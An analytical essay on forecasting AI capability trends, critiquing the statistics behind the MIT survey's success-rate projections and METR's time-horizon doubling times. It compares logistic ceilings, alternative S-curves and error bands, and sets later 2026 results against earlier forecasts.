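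Errors in the workers' time estimates mix up short and long tasks, which makes the measured slope shallower than the true one. The measured yearly gain should hardly change, so the doubling time comes out too short. Mertens and colleagues calculate that these errors could explain the whole difference from METR's slope only if the estimates were typically off by a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausible. Smaller errors could still matter. If the true slope were −0.6, for example, the doubling time would be 5.3 months.

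*How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, argues that a steady doubling time follows almost automatically once a researcher assumes a logistic curve in task length. This is correct for the MIT equation, which has a constant yearly gain and a constant slope, and therefore a constant doubling time. The evidence that progress was steady comes from separate fits to each quarter, which fall reasonably close to the line. The argument seems too strong as a criticism of METR, because METR estimates each model's time horizon separately, so a series of models that solved no additional tasks would produce a flat line.

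Mertens and colleagues recognize the problem with doubling times and prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates. They find that success rates rise by 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year and failure rates halve every 2.2 to 2.8 years, depending on task length. These figures are easier to interpret because they refer to tasks of a fixed length.

They do not apply this preference consistently, however. The paper describes progress at the stricter quality standards as "even faster". The doubling time does fall, to 2.4 months for average-worker quality and 1.6 months for superior quality, but failure rates halve more slowly, every 2.3 to 3.1 years and every 3.2 to 4.5 years respectively.

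This is partly arithmetic, because fewer answers meet the stricter standards, and for the same yearly gain in log-odds, failures halve more slowly when the success rate is low. The log-odds rose slightly more between older and newer models at the superior standard than at the basic one. A manager waiting for fewer bad drafts would still wait longer for the failure rate to halve at the higher standard, whatever the doubling time.

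## Testing how far the result depends on the curve and the number of data points

The MIT equation gives a 94% success rate on 90-minute tasks in January 2030. That figure depends on the curve's maximum, its exact shape, and the number of independent observations of progress it is based on. Anyone with the fitted coefficients can vary these in a spreadsheet and see how the forecast dates change. The dates for success rates up to about 80% hardly change, but those for 90% and above shift by years, and with some reasonable choices the curve never reaches those rates.

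### How high the curve can go

Mertens and colleagues use a curve that rises toward 100%. An S-curve with a lower ceiling *K* has the equation

*p* = *K* / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bt*)).

For any ceiling above 71%, some values of *a* and *b* make the curve pass through the same two points as theirs, 60% in mid-May 2024 and 71% in mid-August 2025. The forecasts then differ as follows:

| Ceiling | December 2026 | January 2030 | Passes 80% | Passes 90% |
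|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 81% | 94% | October 2026 | September 2028 |
| 95% | 80% | 91% | November 2026 | July 2029 |
| 90% | 80% | 88% | January 2027 | Never |
| 85% | 78% | 84% | May 2027 | Never |

Between the two data points, the 100% and 85% curves are never more than 0.4 percentage points apart. Even with 5,000 independent ratings in a quarter, the standard error would be about 0.7 percentage points, so the survey data are too imprecise to distinguish the curves by their shape.

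A ceiling below 100% is quite plausible for this survey. Some careless raters probably got through the filters, and if one rating in ten were a random click, a perfect model would score only 93%. Careful workers also disagree about what a manager would accept. Nearly every example had only one rater, so we can't measure how often a second would have disagreed.

Some of the examples are also ambiguous or omit important information. In the status presentation mentioned earlier, the tracking software shows the project as 65% complete, the finance department has it at 58%, and the model must explain the difference, but the prompt doesn't give the reason. A better model could list the likely explanations more clearly, but it could not know which one was right, and some raters would presumably want the right one. At the office, a model with access to both sets of records might find the reason.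 The ceiling in the survey may therefore differ from the ceiling at work.

The ratings provide one piece of weak evidence about the ceiling on success rates. If the ceiling were 85%, newer models would have less room to improve on short tasks, where success rates are already higher, than on long ones. The slope relating success to task duration would flatten by about 0.06 a year, whereas with a ceiling of 100% it would stay constant. Mertens and colleagues measured a flattening of 0.027 a year, with a standard error of 0.031, which is compatible with both ceilings.

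### Why early data leave the ceiling open

In logistic growth, the percentage growth rate falls steadily as the level *Y* approaches the ceiling. If *q* is the growth rate at the very start and *r* is the growth rate now, then

*K* = *qY* / (*q* − *r*).

*What do adoption patterns of solar panels observed so far tell about governments' incentive?* (2019) uses this formula to explain why forecasters can estimate the final size of a market only after growth has begun to slow. Early on, *r* is almost equal to *q*, so the formula divides by a number close to zero. If growth starts at 50% a year and has slowed to 45% by the time the level reaches 10%, the ceiling is 100%. Measuring 44% instead of 45% gives a ceiling of 83%, and measuring 46% gives 125%. At a level of 60%, where growth has slowed to 20%, the same one-point errors give ceilings of 97% and 103%. Among the countries in the study,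 only Germany had data good enough for an adequate estimate.

*Trying to fit a logistic curve* (2025) shows the same problem in a simulation under ideal conditions, where the data came from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and a little random noise. With 16 points from the lower half of the curve, the fitting software failed to find an answer, and adding more points in that half did not make the fit work. With points reaching up to 88% of the ceiling, its estimates of the ceiling ranged from 0.83 to 1.70, and with points up to 95%, from 0.90 to 1.18.

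The MIT survey instead lacks data from the early part of the curve, which is needed to estimate *q*. On 90-minute tasks, its frontier models start at 60%, which is past the steepest part of the curve for any of the ceilings in the table. With the observed level and growth rate, the formula gives a ceiling of 100% if *q* is 0.41 and 85% if *q* is 0.63. Ratings of much weaker models, say from 2020 to 2022, would therefore help more than thousands of extra ratings of recent ones. In the simulation, too, a few points spread along the curve worked better than many at one end. The forecaster would still have to assume that the same curve describes the whole period.

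Data covering half the curve still don't determine the ceiling precisely. In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Debecker and Modis (1994) ran about 35,000 fits on simulated data. If the data covered at least half of the curve and each point was accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling was accurate to within 20%, with 90% confidence. For a ceiling of 85%, the range is 68% to 102%. The MIT averages are accurate to better than 10%, but for a task of fixed length they cover only about an eighth of the curve.

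Letting the software choose the ceiling also biases the forecast. Modis (2007) warns in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* that fitted curves tend to flatten too early and too low. He tries to correct for this by fitting each curve several times with different weights and keeping the highest ceiling, but his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later. A forecaster who fits a free ceiling to AI success rates or METR's time horizons could easily predict a plateau that isn't there.

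Information from outside the series can narrow the range. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a paper on the Zika outbreak in Brazil, points out that mosquitoes become scarce from May, which limits how late the turning point can be. Knowing the turning point greatly improved the estimate of the outbreak's final size. For the MIT survey, the researchers could mix answers written by experienced workers with the models' answers. If raters accepted 88% of the workers' answers, a ceiling near 88% would be a better starting guess than 100%, although a model might eventually outperform the workers.

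### What the published error band leaves out

Mertens and colleagues calculate the shaded 90% confidence band around the MIT projection from the standard error of the yearly gain, which is 0.020. Multiplying that by 1.645 (for 90% confidence) and by the 5.6 years from mid-May 2024 to January 2030 gives 0.19 in log-odds, or about one percentage point either way at a success rate of 94%.

The band of 93% to 95% for 2030 assumes that the equation is correct and that the past pace continues, so it doesn't mean that the success rate will almost certainly fall in that range. Lowering the ceiling to 85% moves the projection by ten points, far outside the band. Mertens and colleagues warn in the text that other curves could give materially different dates near the top, but the band doesn't include that uncertainty.

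### Twenty models in six quarters

The standard error is also too small because the 31,596 ratings behind the fit cover only 20 different frontier models over six quarters. Several models count as frontier in more than one quarter (Gemini 1.5 Pro in three), so neighboring quarters are not independent either.

Mertens and colleagues cluster their standard errors by rater, which accounts for the fact that some workers may rate all five answers more strictly than others. But this still treats ratings from different workers as independent, which they aren't if something affects every rating of the same model. For example, if a model formats its answers in a way most workers like, or its default settings make it too brief, all of its about 1,600 ratings would shift together. Collecting another 1,600 would not average out that shift.

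At least two features of the survey could cause such shifts. The answers were in a fixed order before February 2026, and GPT-5 helped write and check the examples. If GPT-5's involvement favored its own answers, it would raise the end of the trend in particular, because three of the ten frontier models in the last quarter are versions of GPT-5.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose individual models typically land 0.15 in log-odds above or below the trend, or about three percentage points. With 20 models whose release dates have a standard deviation of half a year, the standard error from this source alone is

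0.15 / (0.5 × √20) = 0.067,

more than three times the published figure. Combining the two gives 0.07, and the 90% band for January 2030 widens from about 93–95% to about 89–97%. The 0.15 is only an assumption, but researchers could replace it with a measured value by fitting one success rate per model and looking at the scatter.

Mertens and colleagues came closest to testing this in the April 2026 version of their paper, where they repeated the analysis with 14 models that met a stricter definition of "frontier". The estimated doubling time rose only from 3.8 to 4.4 months, but its 90% interval became about twice as wide, from 2.9–4.6 months to 2.5–6.2. The trend doesn't seem to depend on the weaker models, though it is much less certain without them.

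### How well past technology trends held up

Trend extrapolation has a better record than these problems might suggest. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested it on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar modules and Japanese beer. They estimated trends from six years of past data, made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, and compared them with later costs. Long-term trends tended to continue, and the forecasts showed no significant bias toward optimism or pessimism up to 11 years ahead. At longer horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

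Their sample probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, that had not improved significantly over the full period. A forecaster in the 1960s would not have known to exclude nuclear power.

The study is more useful for judging how large the errors should be. The MIT regression treats progress as a fixed line, so an unusually good quarter has no effect on later ones. Farmer and Lafond got better forecasts, especially at short range, by assuming that such surprises last and accumulate. In their basic model, a forecast τ periods ahead from *m* observed changes has an expected squared error of

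*s*² × (τ + τ²/*m*),

where *s* is the typical size of a surprise in one period. The τ comes from surprises that have not happened yet, and the τ²/*m* from having estimated the trend on limited data. Once a forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back, most of the error comes from the estimated trend.

The MIT survey covers six quarters, which gives five quarterly changes, and January 2030 is about 17.5 quarters after the last models. The bracket is then 17.5 + 61, or about 79, so the typical error is nearly nine times a typical quarterly surprise. If *s* is 0.05 in log-odds, half the average quarterly gain, the 90% range for a 90-minute task is 88% to 97%. That assumes AI progress is much steadier than in the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied, where the typical yearly surprise was around three-quarters of the yearly improvement. If surprises were that large relative to improvement,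 the range would be 57% to 99%.

This is only an analogy, because costs are not success rates. Their tests also showed that the basic formula understates the squared errors by about half, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Six quarters are too few to show how steady AI progress is, and how wide the forecast range should be depends heavily on that steadiness.

### Other curves through the same points

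Mertens and colleagues tried one alternative to the logistic curve, the complementary log-log, and got similar projections. Its formula is *p* = 1 − exp(−e^*x*), where *x* rises by a constant amount each year. It approaches 100% faster than the logistic curve.

Their own theory suggests a slightly different formula from this one. If a model runs a constant risk of a fatal error at each step, the result is the mirror image, *p* = exp(−e^−*x*), which approaches 100% more slowly. This is the Gompertz curve, which *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) lists with the logistic as the two S-curves that technology forecasters use most. The coefficients in the April version reproduce the survey's 60% success rate only with the formula that approaches 100% faster, so the check seems to have covered only the more optimistic of the two alternatives.

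All three curves can pass through the same 60% and 71%:

| Curve | January 2030 | Passes 90% | Passes 95% | Passes 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log | 98% | January 2028 | February 2029 | October 2030 |
| Logistic | 94% | September 2028 | July 2030 | July 2034 |
| Gompertz | 93% | February 2029 | March 2031 | February 2036 |

The fitted curves differ by about a third of a percentage point within the data, and their projections for December 2026 still range only from 80% to 82%. The researchers' conclusion that another curve gives a similar 2030 projection is fair for success rates, but the date for reaching 99% depends more on the choice of curve.

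All three curves rise to 100% and assume a constant yearly gain, each on its own scale, so the check doesn't test the ceiling or whether progress will continue. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when they extend the same data. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on calendar time with forecasts based on cumulative production. When one was wrong, the other was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

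### What changed between April and July 2026

Comparing the two versions of the MIT paper is one way to check how stable such estimates are. The versions are not independent, since most of the April ratings are probably still in the July data. This is likely because the number of ratings from the fixed-order period, which ended in February, barely changed, from 12,930 to 12,640.

| | April 2026 | July 2026 |
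|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 17,205 | 60,845 |
| Ratings of frontier models | 8,953 | 31,596 |
| Yearly gain in log-odds (standard error) | 0.369 (0.038) | 0.411 (0.020) |
| Success-duration slope (standard error) | −0.387 (0.036) | −0.308 (0.021) |
| Doubling time | 3.8 months | 2.7 months |
| Time for failures to halve | 2.4–3.2 years | 2.2–2.8 years |
| Published projection | 80–95% by 2029 | 88–97% by 2030 |
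| 90-minute task, January 2030 | 92% | 94% |
| 120-hour task, January 2030 | 85% | 89% |

The last two rows evaluate both equations at the same date, unlike the published projections. The forecast for 90-minute tasks rose by less than two points, and the forecast for very long tasks rose by about four. The yearly gain changed by about one standard error of the April estimate, which is a normal amount for a revision.

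The doubling time was much less stable. July's 2.7 months lies outside April's 90% interval of 2.9 to 4.6 months. About two-thirds of the fall came from the flatter slope and the rest from faster progress. The slope probably flattened in large part because more answers were rated in random order. In the July data, the slope is −0.36 for ratings in fixed order and −0.24 for ratings in random order, and the random-order share rose from 25% to 79% between the versions. Random order is the better design, so July's slope is likely closer to the truth. But reporting the shorter doubling time as an acceleration in AI would be misleading, because most of the fall probably came from the change in the survey.

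Most of the broader findings held. The overall success rate stayed at 60%, and legal work still ranked lowest. Newer models still outperformed older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks, and larger models still had their biggest advantage over smaller ones on short tasks.

The slopes for individual kinds of work were less stable. In April, personal care and service had a slope of −0.93, which Mertens and colleagues noted as an exception to the flat pattern. With 1,770 ratings instead of 485, the slope was −0.39. The slope for protective service changed from 0.16 to −0.15. A forecast for one occupational group based on a few hundred ratings should therefore carry very little weight.

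### Reporting a range of dates

1. Fix the event first: the tasks, their length, the quality threshold and the success rate. For the MIT survey, this could be 90% acceptance without edits on 90-minute tasks.

2. Plot one success rate per model, with its release date. State how many models and how many quarters there are next to the number of ratings.

3. Fit the curve with several ceilings, such as 100%, 95% and 90%, or with the rate at which raters accept human work if somebody has measured it. Where the ceiling is too low for the event to happen, write "never" instead of dropping the result.

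4. Repeat with a curve that approaches the ceiling faster and one that approaches it more slowly.

5. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole models, along with raters. Then leave out each model in turn and see whether the date moves.

6. Hide the last two quarters, fit the curve to the rest and forecast them. With only six quarters this is a weak test, but a large miss would still be a warning.

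7. Report the earliest and latest reasonable dates and name the assumption that moves them most. For the example in step 1, varying the curve's shape and allowing for shared errors in the ratings of each model gives roughly late 2027 to mid-2030, provided the ceiling is well above 90%. If it is 90% or lower, the answer is never, at least under this survey's scoring.

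## Comparing exponential and S-curve forecasts of software ability with later results

The MIT survey has not yet produced new ratings that could test its projection. METR's software forecasts are easier to check, because the data go back to 2019 and METR has tested many newer models since people first extended the trend. In early 2025 the best model had a time horizon of just under an hour. At the seven-month doubling time METR published that March, the horizon would have reached eight or nine hours by November 2026. The actual horizon seems to be about a working week. An S-curve three researchers fit to METR's data in February 2026 did much worse, because it levels off at about three and a half hours.

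### How METR gets a doubling time

METR works in two steps. First, it runs a model about six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

log-odds of success = β × (log2 *h* − log2 *t*),

where *t* is the human completion time, *h* is the model's time horizon and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. Take a model with a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.6. Its predicted success rate is 80% on a 12-minute task, 35% on a two-hour task and 20% on a five-hour task.

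METR then plots the horizons of the frontier models against their release dates and fits a straight line to the logarithms:

log2 *h* = *a* + *b* × release date.

With dates in years, *b* is the number of doublings per year. A *b* of 1.86 means a doubling time of 196 days, or a little over six months, which METR rounds to seven.

The second step treats every horizon as exact, so the very rough estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 counts as much as the one for the first GPT-4, whose 95% confidence interval ran only from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes. The R² of 0.98 for METR's line is not strong evidence for a constant doubling time, because the horizons grew from seconds to hours, and almost any series that rises that much will lie close to a straight line on a log scale, even if its growth rate changes toward the end.

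A further problem for forecasters who need a success rate above 50% is that the curve in the first step has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. According to METR, a model that improves on very hard tasks can get a lower 80% horizon, because the improvement flattens the whole curve.

### Three versions of the trend

The 2025 result used 170 tasks. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the set to 228, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated 14 models on the new set and calculated the doubling time for three periods:

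| Models released since | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(The top right figure uses the original estimates for models from before 2023, which METR did not retest.)

The two recent doubling times shortened by about a fifth, mostly because the tasks changed, not because new models were added. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

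The starting date matters even more. On the original tasks, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.5 minutes, and GPT-4o, released six months later, had a horizon of 9.2 minutes. Measured from that version of GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, the doubling time is about 147 days. Measured from GPT-4o, it is 113 days, because this leaves out six months in which the horizon hardly grew. A forecaster who cites "the recent trend" should therefore say which models it includes.

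METR published its latest version in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones that require judgment, on which models remain weaker. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months.

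This doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up again in 2026. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which lies between the Time Horizon 1.1 figures for models since 2023 and since 2024. News reports make the comparison harder by misstating the earlier result. For example, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that the original plot showed a doubling every four months, but the original headline figure was seven months. Four months is close to the Time Horizon 1.1 figure for models since 2023.

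### An S-curve through the same data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fit an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 frontier models in METR's data, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Unlike the success rates in the MIT survey, time horizons have no built-in maximum, so any ceiling has to be estimated from the data.

The new S-curve's fitted inflection point, where growth in minutes per year is fastest, was June 6, 2025. METR had also considered an S-curve, but put the inflection far in the future. The new S-curve's mean squared error was 27 minutes squared, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, so the typical miss was about 5 minutes for the S-curve and 18 for the exponential.

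#### Why the S-curve fits so well

The comparison depends heavily on measuring errors in minutes. A 20% error adds about 1,200 to the sum of squared errors for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which has a horizon of 173 minutes on the original tasks, but only about 1 for the first GPT-4, which has a horizon of 5.4 minutes. The S-curve was chosen to minimize this sum, so it fits the last few models closely, and the early ones have almost no effect on it.

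METR fits its exponential by minimizing errors in the logarithm of the time horizon, so a 20% miss counts about the same for every model. The S-curve fits poorly on that scale. With its inflection in June 2025 and a height that fits the 2025 models, it puts the first GPT-4's horizon at well under half a minute, less than a tenth of the measured value.

Either scale can be valid. Someone who cares only about the next few months may reasonably give the newest models more weight. But a curve will nearly always look better when it is scored on the quantity it was fit to minimize, and the S-curve also has three adjustable parameters, while the exponential has two.

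Another result in the paper shows that the scores are weak evidence about the curve's shape. Ge and colleagues tried a model that multiplies two exponentials, one for an AI's basic ability and one for its reasoning. It scored 2,875, more than eight times worse than METR's exponential. With the reasoning part set to zero, this model is the same as METR's exponential, so it should be able to fit at least as well. It scored worse because Ge and colleagues fit it to success and failure on individual tasks instead of to horizons in minutes. They acknowledge that this makes comparing the scores unfair.

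#### Checking the ceiling

A logistic curve is symmetrical, so its ceiling is twice its height at the inflection. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 94 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July, had one of 109 minutes. The curve must therefore be at roughly 105 minutes at its inflection in early June, which puts the ceiling at about 210 minutes, or three and a half hours.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
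|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (last in the fit) | November 2025 | 2.9 hours | 1.4–6.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.8–21 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week | Not reported |

METR's estimate for Opus 4.5, published on December 19, 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date, was already above the ceiling. By itself this was weak evidence against the ceiling, because the lower end of the interval is below three and a half hours. METR added Opus 4.6 eleven days after the paper's date, and the whole interval for that model is above the ceiling.

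The Opus 4.6 estimate uses the newer tasks, which gave some models longer horizons. Raising the ceiling by 55%, the largest increase METR found for any model, brings it only to 5.4 hours, at the bottom of the interval. A working week is more than eleven times the original ceiling.

Doubling times also offered a simpler check at the time. On an S-curve, each doubling takes longer than the one before. The percentage growth rate falls to half its initial level by the inflection, and under the S-curve forecast it should have been below a fifth by the time GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out. But from o3 to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about every 137 days, faster than the long-run average. One noisy estimate at the end of that period could make this figure misleading, but there was no sign of the slowdown an S-curve implies.

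#### Base ability and reasoning

The paper's second model is more interesting, because it gives a reason why growth might slow. It treats the time horizon as a product:

time horizon = γ₁ × base ability × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning ability).

Base ability comes from training bigger models on more data. Reasoning ability comes from training a model to work through a problem before it answers, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. Models without this training get a zero for reasoning. Each kind of ability follows its own S-curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes.

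Base ability and reasoning multiply, so one can keep the horizon growing after the other has leveled off. If base ability stops improving while better reasoning triples the reasoning factor, the horizon still triples. Two temporary improvements, one after the other, could therefore look like one steady exponential to someone who sees only the total. Ge and colleagues estimated that base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026.

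They also proved more generally that a product of S-curves with evenly spaced inflections grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each component levels off, and stops growing after the last one does. In this simplified version of the model, the percentage growth rate can only fall. But METR's doubling times for recent models are shorter than the long-run figure, which means growth has sped up. Growth in the full model can speed up for a while because reasoning is added partway through.

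The two-part model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and levels off afterward. Both curves were too low even before they separated. A seven-month doubling from early 2025 gives roughly five hours by July 2026, but Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours that February. A supporter of the two-part model could reply that a third improvement must have arrived, and that may be true. But a model that can add another S-curve whenever growth continues can't be used to predict when growth will end. Ge and colleagues leave it to people who know the field to judge whether another breakthrough is coming.

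#### What the authors were trying to show

Ge and colleagues never published the three-and-a-half-hour ceiling as a forecast, so it would be unfair to treat it as a failed prediction. They called continued exponential growth plausible and said their aim was "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth". But they also said that the data do not support exponential growth and that the inflection point had already passed, and later measurements count against these stronger claims.

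The narrower point about fragility is right, and *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* makes it more convincingly by fitting four plausible curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data with the same statistical method. All four fit about equally well and give similar results for the past, but their forecasts differ widely. METR objects to logistic fits because early data don't determine the ceiling, but that doesn't rule one out.

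### Forecasts for the end of 2026

Exponential forecasts also missed. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, published a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. She explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that she started from Opus 4.5's time horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and she raised this a little because recent growth might have been faster.

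A reader can repeat the calculation with the doubling times from METR's original tasks. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4.8 hours and was released about 402 days before the end of 2026.

| Doubling time | Models released since | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 2019 | 20 hours |
| 165 days | 2023 | 26 hours |
| 109 days | 2024 | 62 hours |

All three rows assume exponential growth starting from the same model. They differ by a factor of three after 13 months only because they use different models to estimate the growth rate. On the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, the range is wider, from 22 to 124 hours. Cotra's 24-hour forecast was based mostly on the long-run trend.

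By March 5 she thought her software forecasts were "much too conservative". METR had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, already half her median forecast for the end of the year. She didn't take that number literally, because the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The results on individual tasks persuaded her more. The test set had 19 software tasks that would take a person over eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. She now guessed that agents would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if a time horizon that long could be measured.

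The November figure falls between her two forecasts. It matches the 80th percentile of her January range if a working week is 40 hours, so her median was too low but her range was reasonable. Her March guess now looks too high, although METR may still measure a stronger model before the year ends, and the November tasks are not the ones she had in mind. She had raised her central guess from 24 hours to over 100 because of one surprising model, which was probably too much.

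In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. METR estimated the horizon of GPT-5, released that month, at about 2.3 hours. He concluded that progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not by much. Six months later, METR's estimate for the best model was above eight hours.

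#### Measuring horizons beyond a day

These forecasts are hard to score precisely, because the tests have not kept up with the models. METR warns that any measurement above 16 hours on its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks is unreliable. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer, METR had timed people on only five, and the rest have estimated times. Its results also lacked several important models from the first half of 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

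The new tasks should help with this, but a horizon of several weeks may not mean quite the same thing as a horizon of several hours. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, because the problems don't depend on each other. Cotra suspects that many software projects lasting months are likewise collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of any size, with some agents managing others.

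She doubts that splitting up a long project would fully work, because dividing six months of work so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. Even partial success would matter for METR's 2025 forecast of month-long tasks, because the length of the tasks agents can complete could jump once they learn to divide up a project. A straight line fit to shorter tasks would not predict that jump.

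The forecasts are also weak evidence about work outside tests like METR's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google report for their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The tasks differ, so the gap doesn't show that METR's curve has the wrong shape, but a one-week horizon doesn't necessarily mean that AI can do a week of ordinary office work.

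### How much depends on the analysis

Two reanalyses from late 2026 examine whether METR's statistical choices could have produced the trend. Both still show the growth, but give reasons to be less sure about individual horizons.

#### Is each doubling equally hard?

METR's method assumes that every doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line with a single spline for all the models. A spline is a smooth curve made of joined pieces, and theirs could bend to fit the data provided that longer tasks never became easier. The spline predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's method did.

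They found that difficulty hardly rises between task lengths of 2 and 30 minutes, and rises almost in a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The first GPT-4 had a horizon of around four minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour by early 2025, so models crossed most of the easier 2-to-30-minute range between those releases.

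This makes the later growth more impressive, because each doubling since early 2025 has required a larger improvement than the doublings just before it, yet the doubling time has not lengthened. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and note that METR estimates the horizons without using release dates.

Their result also calls for caution about longer tasks. If difficulty rises slowly between, say, week-long and month-long tasks, models will progress from one to the other quickly without any change in the pace of AI research. If difficulty rises steeply, the trend will appear to slow. A forecaster can't tell which will happen from tasks that mostly take less than a day.

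#### How accurate are the human times?

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. Only a few people attempted each task, some of them failed, and some tasks have only an estimated time. Allowing for this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals on the horizons by 14%. Counting failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because the people who failed would have needed longer.

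The largest effect came from assuming that all the recorded times are too long or too short by about as much as one person's time typically differs from another's. This moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the horizons are too low by the same factor, correcting them moves the line on METR's chart up without changing its slope.

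METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, who would finish them faster than a typical professional. This would make the long tasks look shorter than they should and understate the horizons of recent models, so true growth would be faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more data from METR.

METR has found a smaller problem of the same kind in its own work. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake with regularization, a setting that discourages steep curves. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less (METR, 2026). Recent models solve most of the tasks, so their curves fall to 50% only near the end of the data, and a slightly flatter curve reaches 50% at a much longer task length.

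An error in the level of the horizons matters less for a forecast date than it seems. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about eight months at the 196-day rate and a little over four months at the latest rate. The effect of an error in the doubling time is small at first but grows with every year of the projection.

### Extending the trend and calling its end

METR's exponential has been a better guide than the S-curve, but only if the forecaster allows for a changing growth rate. Kwa and colleagues expected AI to complete month-long software tasks around mid-2029. Going from 40 hours to the 167 in a working month requires just over two doublings. That gives a date of mid-2027 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or early 2028 if each takes seven. Both dates are more than a year earlier than the original central estimate, and both still refer to a 50% success rate on tasks like METR's. It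 makes sense to report both, since a forecaster who used only the long-run rate in 2025 would have underestimated progress, and one who uses only the recent rate now could overestimate it.

Before announcing that the trend has ended, a forecaster should look for doublings that take longer and longer across several models, on tasks that the best models still often fail. A fitted S-curve with an inflection in the past is not enough, because the fitting method can produce one while the horizon is still doubling on schedule.

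A real slowdown would take time to notice. Suppose the doubling time went from 3.6 months to 7.2. After 7.2 months, the horizon would have doubled once instead of twice, so it would be half of what the old trend predicted. On the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from about half the estimate to 2.3 times it. With that much uncertainty, one model's result could easily miss a slowdown of this size, or just as easily suggest one that hadn't happened. With only a few frontier models a year, it would probably take about a year to be confident whether growth had slowed.

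The S-curve's failure here is not evidence against using one for success rates, as Mertens and colleagues do, because success rates have to level off at or below 100%.

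## Judging whether the past pace can continue

The MIT and METR projections both express progress as a function of time. In the MIT equation, a model released a year later gains 0.411 in log-odds. The improvement itself comes from developers training models with more computing power, finding better algorithms, collecting better data, doing more reinforcement learning and using more computing power on each answer. The trend will hold only while these inputs together keep growing as they did.

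### What the release date stands in for

Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into building a model. A better algorithm reaches the same performance with less compute, so researchers often multiply training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute". If a developer triples its training compute and finds an algorithm that needs only a third as much, its effective compute grows ninefold. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to successful attempts. This works best when a computer can check the answers. Using more compute at run time mostly means letting the model reason for longer before it answers.

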